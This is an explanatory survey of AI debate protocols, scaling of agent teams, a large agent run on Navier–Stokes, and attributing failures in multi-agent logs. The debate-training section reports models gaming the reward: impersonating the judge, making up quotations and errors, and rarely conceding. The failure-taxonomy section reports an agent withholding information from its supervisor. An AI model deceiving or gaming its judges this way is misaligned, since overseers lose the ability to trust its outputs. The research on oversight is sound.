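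*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presented a protocol in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that people could check, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the mistake:

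1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into parts, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. That part becomes the next claim.
4. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim, and Alice wins or loses points according to how far Bob's figure was from the truth and whether she named the right direction.

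Alice also earns more points the closer her answer is to Bob's first estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. She earns further points for catching inconsistencies between his probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts.

With the four ranges, Bob can say that x has a 0% chance of being prime and that each range has a 75% chance of containing no factor. These figures are consistent, because he knows that exactly one range contains a factor. Suppose Alice picks a range, says that 75% is too low, and the truth then comes out. She gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so on average she gains

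¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit any dishonest prover to roughly this result without using much more computation than the prover, as long as each claim has only a few parts.

For an honest Alice to win, the protocol needs a further assumption called stability. A way of dividing a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of those would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 steps fails if any one step does, so ρ is 1,000. An honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim. If d is 2, this minimum is 1/64 for the drug and one in a billion for the proof, which is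 far too little to train on.

If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, she may lose. But a dishonest Alice still can't gain on average, so the stability assumption affects the protocol's usefulness, not its safety. Alice must also know the right answers to the parts. Three of the current co-authors found and corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

Models also do not always learn the best strategy. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that agents trained in prover-estimator games learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

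### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a stand-in for greater ability. In 2018 Irving and colleagues used a judge program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a particular wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time without that rule. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the players commit to an answer in their first message.

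In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested language models on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, had read the story, but the judge had not. They argued for different answers over three rounds. For comparison, some judges questioned a single "consultant", which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

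| Help for the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges of debates became more accurate, while judges who heard only a consultant became less accurate. Having an opponent apparently made persuasive arguments less likely to mislead judges. But the debaters could also quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Without that check, a debater could have invented a story in which its answer was correct.

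### Judges who can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. It uses nine sets of questions, including some about mathematics, logic and images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but this was an easy comparison because half the consultants argued for a wrong answer. Debate also generally beat a judge answering alone, a harder test, when the judge couldn't see the source article, though letting the judge read the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage, and the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from the quotations, which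 gave the judge information it lacked.

The results were more encouraging when a model chose which side to argue. If it chose the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing the mistake if an opponent argued against it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found clearer gains on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. Judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of debater and judge, with no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique may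 be enough when the judge can test its claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Giving the models opposed incentives may not suit every judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models tried to resolve their disagreements step by step before a judge decided. With one pair of models, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse.

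### Training to win

None of these experiments used models trained on the judge's verdicts, although training is the main purpose of the proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on such verdicts, using competition mathematics. Alice, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved a problem, and Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticized her solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

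When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while her accuracy fell from its peak of 72.6%. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed almost half the gap between that result and her peak without Bob. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on questions without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

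Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. With a weaker judge, he made up quotations and errors. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for winning, and late in training he rarely conceded.

An overseer can check the specific claims in the message log, but the log isn't a record of what either model believes. The judge doesn't see the models' private reasoning, and a debater may attack a solution it has found to be correct.

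### People as judges

In 2018 Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology.

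Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. A consultant made no significant difference. Combining several people's choices, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy further.

Model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheaper model therefore needs to test that model on questions with known answers.

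A debate opponent may matter more as models become more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to one persuader at a time. Language models gained less from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did, and when people were initially unsure, the models were about equally good at persuading them of true and false claims.

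## Teams of agents from ten to ten thousand

Debates usually involve a few agents and one question at a time. Teams of two to thousands of agents can also spend hours or days on a program or a proof. Large teams are expensive, so developers need to know when a team does better than one agent and how to organize it. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting answers, partly because researchers compared their teams with different baselines.

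### Work that divides and work that does not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- agents that worked separately, with a program combining their results
- workers that reported to a lead agent
- peers that sent one another messages
- a lead agent whose workers could also talk to one another

Kim and colleagues tried these designs with three model families on four sets of tasks, 180 combinations in all. Every design had the same tools and token budget.

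Teams with a lead agent scored 80.9% higher than a single agent on financial analysis. These questions divide easily, since one worker can look up a company's revenue while another looks up its costs. On web research, teams of peers scored 9.2% higher than a single agent, and teams with a lead only 0.2% higher. On planning how to craft objects in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Each step uses up materials and changes what is possible next, so agents can't easily work on separate steps. When the token budget is fixed, messages between agents also leave fewer tokens for the task.

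Once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding others tended to help little or do harm. Better models may therefore need teams less for the same work, but people also give better models harder work. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

### Ten teams of ten

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested larger teams on 12 long tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics processors, working out the source of groundwater pollution from well measurements, and filling in missing proofs in Lean. On most tasks, agents could submit their work to an automatic scorer as often as every few minutes. Only the best submission counted. The agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone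 can download, and on all but one task each worked for 12 hours.

Agents in a team were peers with no assigned roles. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum, a simple form of blackboard with commands to post a note, list titles and read a note. The forum attached each agent's best score so far to its posts. The instructions suggested reporting clear successes and failures, but agents could ignore the forum.

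The table gives results for six of the tasks. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Proofs in Lean | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graphics program A | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
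| Placing advertisements | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Graphics program B | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

One team of ten agents beat the best of ten lone agents on eight of the 12 tasks, and ten teams beat the best of 100 lone agents on ten of the tasks. On graphics program B, nearly every attempt failed, so agents had little to share.

The teams also let a cheap model compete with an expensive one. Eight teams of the small model scored 52.0 on the Lean proofs, while five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.9 for the same price. The small model's teams scored higher on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues could compare the two at equal cost.

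### Mean plus spread

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a formula for the best of several attempts. Suppose five attempts score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One chosen at random scores 5.4 on average, and the better of two chosen at random scores 7.1. Extra attempts help only because the scores differ, so a hundred attempts that all scored 5.4 would be no better than one.

Let B be the total number of agents and k the number in each team, so that there are B/k teams. If one team's score has mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean), and scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is roughly

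μ + σ√(2 ln(B/k))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the task of classifying points in a network, called Graph Node Classification, the formula works out like this with 100 agents:

| | 100 lone agents | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Spread, σ | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Number of attempts, B/k | 100 | 10 |
| √(2 ln(B/k)) | 3.03 | 2.15 |
| Predicted best | 87.9 | 97.2 |
| Measured best | 81.5 | 95.1 |

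The square root is convenient but somewhat too large. The exact multipliers, 2.51 and 1.54, give predictions of 81.7 and 92.1.

Grouping the agents into teams cuts the number of attempts by a factor of ten, but the multiplier falls by much less, while the teams' higher mean counts in full. With the exact multipliers, teams needed to average only 16.5 points more than lone agents to do better, and they averaged 26.9 more. One team of 100 makes a single attempt, so B/k is 1, its logarithm is 0, and only the mean remains. A team that large is worthwhile only if its average is better than the best result of several smaller teams.

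The formula correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would do better on nine of the 12 tasks. It is less accurate when scores don't follow a bell curve. On graphics program A, lone agents' scores bunched just below 12, as if they had hit a limit, so further attempts added almost nothing, while the average team reached 13.1. The formula doesn't include such a limit, and it failed to predict nearly all of the teams' 40% advantage.

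### Copying, crowding and a manager

The forum posts give some idea of how the agents helped one another. Within the first hour, agents began adding tags such as WIN and FAIL to their reports. On the pollution task, after one agent announced its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates started doing the same. In one run, after an agent posted a new best solution, six of its eight teammates submitted the same solution in under ten minutes.

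Copying lets a small team build on its best work, but Wang and colleagues think it also leads a large team to settle on one approach too early. They ran teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four, teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64. When the task was mapping underground rock from gravity measurements, one team of 100 scored 27.5, while ten teams of ten scored 34.6 and the best of 100 agents working alone scored 33.1.

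The evidence about very large teams is limited, because there were only one to five runs of each size. The forum also worked less well for them, because it held thousands of posts and its index listed only the newest 100 titles and whatever an agent hadn't read. Small teams could see everything. A better index might have helped. Ten was not always the best size, since on Graph Node Classification two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100.

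Wang and colleagues then replaced the forum with a lead agent, which assigned work to the others and collected their reports. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than both lone agents and teams with a forum at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten teams with a lead scored 68.4, below the average for teams with a forum. Workers had to wait for the lead and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it.

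Teams helped less with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They beat lone agents on three of eight tasks, and on one of these their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. Three tasks were ties, and lone agents did slightly better on the Lean proofs. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that capable agents gain less from working in teams.

### A lead agent for programmers

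Lead agents did better in a study of software teams, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026). The study used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents receive a finished program and its documentation. They can run the program but not look inside it, and they have to write a new one that behaves the same way. Hidden tests check the result. The lead divided the job and combined its workers' results, while each worker saw only its own part.

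When GPT-5.6 Sol played every role, teams averaging four to five workers scored higher than a single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and most took longer. A lead agent that kept working while its workers were busy saved time, but it often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. It scored about six points lower unless it was instructed to collect every report first.

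Samway and colleagues measured efficiency as the extra points a team earned for each extra $100:

η = (team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

Using workers only for planning gave the best return, at 3.8 points per $100, compared with 1.4 for using them at every stage. The workers ran the original program in many ways to find out how it behaved, and the lead then wrote and tested the new program by itself. Both arrangements reached the same score, but using workers only for planning cost half as much.

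With Sol as the lead, planners running Luna, the cheapest model in the same family, produced 47.5% of the improvement that Sol planners did, for 13.9% of the added cost. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol working alone. Adding planners helped at every team size up to 16, while extra programmers and testers stopped helping beyond four. More programmers split the code into more files, which the lead then had to fit together.

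The best use of workers depends on what makes the task hard. In Commit0, another set of tasks, agents start with the tests and an outline of the program, so they have less to discover, and workers helped most by writing code.

Samway and colleagues also let agents message anyone while they worked. This did not raise the scores of teams using Sol or the mid-priced model, Terra, and it lowered the scores of Luna teams by 4.4 to 7.1 points. In Sol teams that used workers at every stage, 84% of messages went to the lead, which would have received the workers' reports anyway, and only 4% went from one worker to another.

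### Three roles that did the work of one

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested a common design in which agents take turns. A planner sets a goal, an executor chooses each action, and a critic comments when progress stalls. All three used the same small model, and a program repeatedly rewrote their instructions and kept the versions that worked best. The team and a single executor had the same number of model calls for this tuning. Earlier studies had compared them over the same number of practice tasks, which gave the team more computation.

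On ALFWorld, a set of 134 text-based household chores, the tuned team completed 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%. The difference is two chores, which could easily be due to chance, and the team made 1.8 times as many calls per chore. On a shopping task, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, a difference that may also be due to chance. The tuning left the planner's and critic's instructions empty. Both still ran with default instructions, but the critic never changed the executor's decision.

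### Different tasks, checks and rivals

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in their tasks, in how agents could check their work, and in the baselines used for comparison.

| Study | Work | When agents could check it | The team's rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Finance, web research, planning | Varied by task | One agent with the same token budget | From 70% worse to 81% better |
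| Wang and colleagues | Improving a solution for hours | Throughout, on most tasks | Best of the same number of lone agents | Teams of ten won on 10 of 12 tasks |
| Samway and colleagues | Recreating a program | Throughout, by running the original | One agent, one attempt | Better, at 3 to 7 times the cost |
| Dylan and colleagues | Chores and shopping | Mainly at the end | One agent with tuned instructions | No clear gain |

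Ten agents can try ten different ways to speed up a program and combine whatever works. But a household chore is a chain of actions, so a planner and a critic can only comment on what the executor is already doing. Anthropic's agents searched for security flaws in software, and those that coordinated could choose where to look, build their own tools and specialize. If one missed a flaw, the others' work was unaffected. Anthropic expects coordination to be much harder in large software projects, where agents depend on one another's work. In Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the software company Cursor describes a large team of agents that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a demonstration but was far from a polished product.

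A reliable check also makes messages more useful. On Wang and colleagues' forum, a post that reported a faster program came with a measured score, so others could tell whether it was worth copying. In the debates about maths questions, agents had only one another's arguments to judge by and sometimes abandoned right answers. A team without a scorer also has to decide which of its solutions is best at the end, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge would be a separate problem.

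The choice of baseline matters most when deciding whether to use a lead agent. Samway and colleagues compared their teams with a single attempt by one agent, which cost a fraction as much. For the price of a team, a developer could buy three to seven separate attempts and keep the program that best matched the original. Samway and colleagues did not test this, so the advantage of a lead over repeated attempts is unproven. Wang and colleagues did make such a comparison on their own tasks, and using a lead gave worse results. However, their lead was a much weaker model than Sol, and Samway and colleagues found that the lead's ability limits what a team can achieve. A lead also has more to do in software, where the work must end up as one consistent program, than on tasks where every worker already has a complete solution.

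*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), by Park and colleagues, supports the case for peers. The researchers gave identical agents a shared log of verified progress and compared teams of up to five with the best of an equal number of agents working alone. The teams' advantage was larger with five agents than with three. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, teams did better on some tasks even when lone agents had plenty of time, and a team completed one task that no lone agent did. The benefit was greatest on long tasks that allow checks along the way.

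### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest published run so far was assigned a mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that such a flow can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

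OpenAI describes the work roughly as follows:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.
2. The researchers gave groups different versions of each question. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to find a breakdown.
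3. A team of nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction.
4. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put these into new instructions for the groups.
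6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents that had received such instructions found the proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

People made several important decisions. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, moved the computing power and decided when groups should share ideas. Keeping the groups apart at first probably helped them explore different approaches, as it did for Wang and colleagues' small teams. OpenAI's successful group was 100 times as large as the biggest of those teams, but it used a far stronger model, and OpenAI published no comparison with smaller groups.

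The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and generated about 130 billion tokens. If nearly all of this came from 10,000 agents, each sent around 270 messages, or three an hour. They generated about 48,000 tokens for every message, so most of the work would not appear in a message log. A person reading the log at ten seconds a message would need 7,500 hours. Lean lets people trust the proof without reading the log, but verifying the proof doesn't show what else the agents did. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout.

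Because the agents communicated in text, the model could be replaced partway through. A new version can read the old one's notes and messages, and the other agents don't need to be told about the change.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the agents' roughly 300 billion tokens across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra (Willison). The Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million at the same price.

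The rumours turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. The company could not rule out that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

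### Training models to work with peers

Early products that ran several agents needed little coordination. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the examples of Grok 4 Heavy, in which several copies of a model attempt the same task, and Claude's research system, in which workers look into separate questions. Unlike the agents in these systems, coding agents change the same code, so their edits can conflict. Programmers have workarounds for this, but Epoch AI expects the same difficulty in other kinds of work and thinks developers will train models to handle it.

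Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, explained that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train" and did not describe the method in detail.

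He had long thought that researchers gave agents too much fixed structure. OpenAI's newer agents organize themselves to suit the task. They can do this without being asked, as hundreds did during an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents in AgentsNet, which used models from 2024 and 2025, often failed to agree on a strategy in time.

Training agents to cooperate also has risks. An agent that has learned to treat messages as coming from helpful peers may trust messages from a stranger's agent in the same way, which would make it easier to turn into a confused deputy. As in debates, agreement among even thousands of copies of one model can be weak evidence that they are right.

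### Speed and credit

Brown gives most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof to the model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said. He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown describes a team of agents as a way to get an answer sooner. Models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so several agents think in parallel. This is less efficient than using one agent, because no single agent has the whole context.

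The team's share is hard to express as a percentage because the model and the team depended on each other. A weak model might never have found the proof with any number of agents, and the strong model alone might have taken years. Brown's figure makes more sense as a judgement about whether OpenAI had improved the model or the team more.

Economists who study research have a measure for this kind of trade-off. If N people work on a problem together, they progress about N^λ times as fast as one person, where λ is usually between 0 and 1. They call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. If it is 1, twice as many people finish in half the time, and a lower value means that some of the extra effort goes to waste. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for teams of people. This would give the following speeds relative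 to a single agent:

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |

Nobody has shown that Ord's range also holds for 10,000 agents and OpenAI's newer model. If it does, one agent would have needed between one and about six years to match the 88-hour run, and the team used 16 to 100 times as much computation as that agent would have.

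In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and further agents added much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The writer Ramez Naam likewise concludes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mostly makes the work faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly.

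In Park and colleagues' experiments, however, teams did better than lone agents that had ample time. One possible reason is that an agent's context window fills up, however long the agent is allowed to work. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Graph Node Classification, lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after 12. If a lone agent stops making progress, a team's benefit can no longer be described as a multiple of that agent's speed, because the agent might never finish.

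Ord made his estimate while asking whether teams of agents could speed up AI research. Mathematicians' work is mostly thinking, which agents can do in parallel, but AI researchers also have to train models and wait for the results. Brown does not expect teams of agents to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, though he did not rule out their making it three times faster.

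## Finding out from messages what went wrong

Language-model agents usually write to one another in plain language, so people can read their messages without special tools. This ought to make a team of agents easier to oversee than a program whose parts exchange coded data. Researchers have tested part of this claim by collecting failed runs and measuring how well people, or other language models, can find the mistake in the record.

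### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected records of 1,642 runs, called traces, from seven multi-agent systems. Experts read 150 traces and grouped the problems they noticed, without starting from a fixed list. They revised the definitions of these groups until people working separately mostly chose the same labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then used the definitions to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was lower, with a kappa of 0.77.

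The resulting list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several failures.

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
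| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Between agents (32.4%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
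| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The group names partly reflect a judgement about what to fix. For example, repeated steps count as a design problem, but a more capable model might repeat fewer steps with the same design.

Some failures are also easier to see in a log than others. In one run, a supervisor told another agent to log in with an email address. The agent read in the documentation that it needed a phone number, but tried the email address anyway and did not mention the problem. Annotators could recognize this as withheld information only because the trace showed what the agent had read. Where a trace leaves that out, the same failure can look like an ordinary mistake, so the true share of such failures may be higher than 0.9%.

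The list also depends on the systems in the study, which had a shared workspace and a common program coordinating the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents with private states and finds failures that MAST doesn't include, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

### Which agent, and at which step

It is harder to find the cause of one particular failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. The decisive step of a failed run is then

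the smallest t for which Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

The Who&When collection contains 184 failures. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program assembled for each task, with logs of at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed, and some of its logs run to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before they discussed them.

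Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the same job. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guesses. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, but it was still right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guesses. On the longest logs, every method's success rate at finding the step was close to zero.

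### The price of a carpet

A short invented example shows why the right step is hard to find. A customer asks a team of agents for the cost of carpeting a hall but leaving the stage bare. The hall measures 12 by 8 metres, of which the stage takes up 24 square metres, and carpet costs €30 per square metre. The right answer is 72 × €30 = €2,160. The log contains these messages:

| Step | Sender | Message |
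|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead | Asks the plan reader for the floor area of the hall |
| 2 | Plan reader | Reports an area of 12 × 8 = 96 square metres |
| 3 | Lead | Asks the pricing agent for the cost of 96 square metres of carpet |
| 4 | Pricing agent | Reports 96 × €30 = €2,880 |
| 5 | Lead | Asks the checker to check the quote |
| 6 | Checker | Confirms that 96 × €30 is €2,880 |
| 7 | Lead | Tells the customer that the carpet will cost €2,880 |

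The error becomes visible at step 7, but its cause is step 1, where the lead forgot the stage. Someone checking the steps in between for false statements would find none, since the hall does have an area of 96 square metres and that much carpet does cost €2,880.

Step 1 is decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition, because a correct question would have led to the correct price. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead put the decisive failure at the point where a later agent misses the mistake, if that agent was responsible for catching it. Step 6 is therefore decisive by their rule if the checker was supposed to compare the quote with the customer's request, but step 1 is still decisive if the checker was only supposed to check the multiplication. The log above doesn't show which was the case, because it contains what the checker wrote but not its instructions.

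Experts also disagree about which step went wrong in real logs. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first labelled failures independently, their agreement about the step was only moderate to substantial. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore keeps annotators' different views in its test set instead of merging them into one answer.

### Tracing an error backwards

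Newer methods try to trace an error back to its source. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one model draws a graph of which steps reused faulty work from earlier ones. A second model starts at a suspicious step and works backwards, checking each connection against the original log. In the carpet example, it could trace the price to the area, and the area to the question that produced it.

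Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also work back from the final failure. They choose up to four suspect steps and ask a model which correction would have prevented the failure, but they don't rerun the team to test the answer. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, use an ordinary program to link steps that share a distinctive number or phrase, or where one agent hands work to another. A model then reads mainly the linked steps, which reduces the cost.

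These methods find the exact step much more often than the first ones did:

| Method | Model | Correct answer supplied? | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | | | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time | GPT-4o | In half the tests | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | No | 55.2% | 29.3% |
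| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 52.4% | 32.8% |

Better models help even without a special method. Claude Opus 5 found 46.4% of the steps in the short logs by reading them from start to finish. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report 39.3% on long logs for Claude Opus 4.8 with a simple prompt, higher than any long-log figure in the table. They seem to have tested only 28 of those logs, so the difference could easily be chance.

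Long runs remain difficult. On 1,140 other logs, which averaged 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step at most 23.6% of the time and came within five steps 36.2% of the time. The strongest models might do better, but Luo and colleagues did not try them on these logs.

Higher scores can be misleading. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program that found 90.9% of the faulty steps when researchers had planted the errors, but only 27.1% when the failures had happened naturally. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the planted errors in this test set contain cues that reveal them. A program can also score fairly well without reading anything if most errors in a collection occur early and it always guesses an early step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much a method improves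 on guesses based on position alone.

### What fuller logs add

Who&When records what agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from this information. They collected 220 failures with complete records, then hid parts of those records to measure the effect. With the agents' outputs alone, a model found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the complete record, it found them in 66% and 30%. When the model could also rerun the system from a suspect step, it found the right step in 33% of cases.

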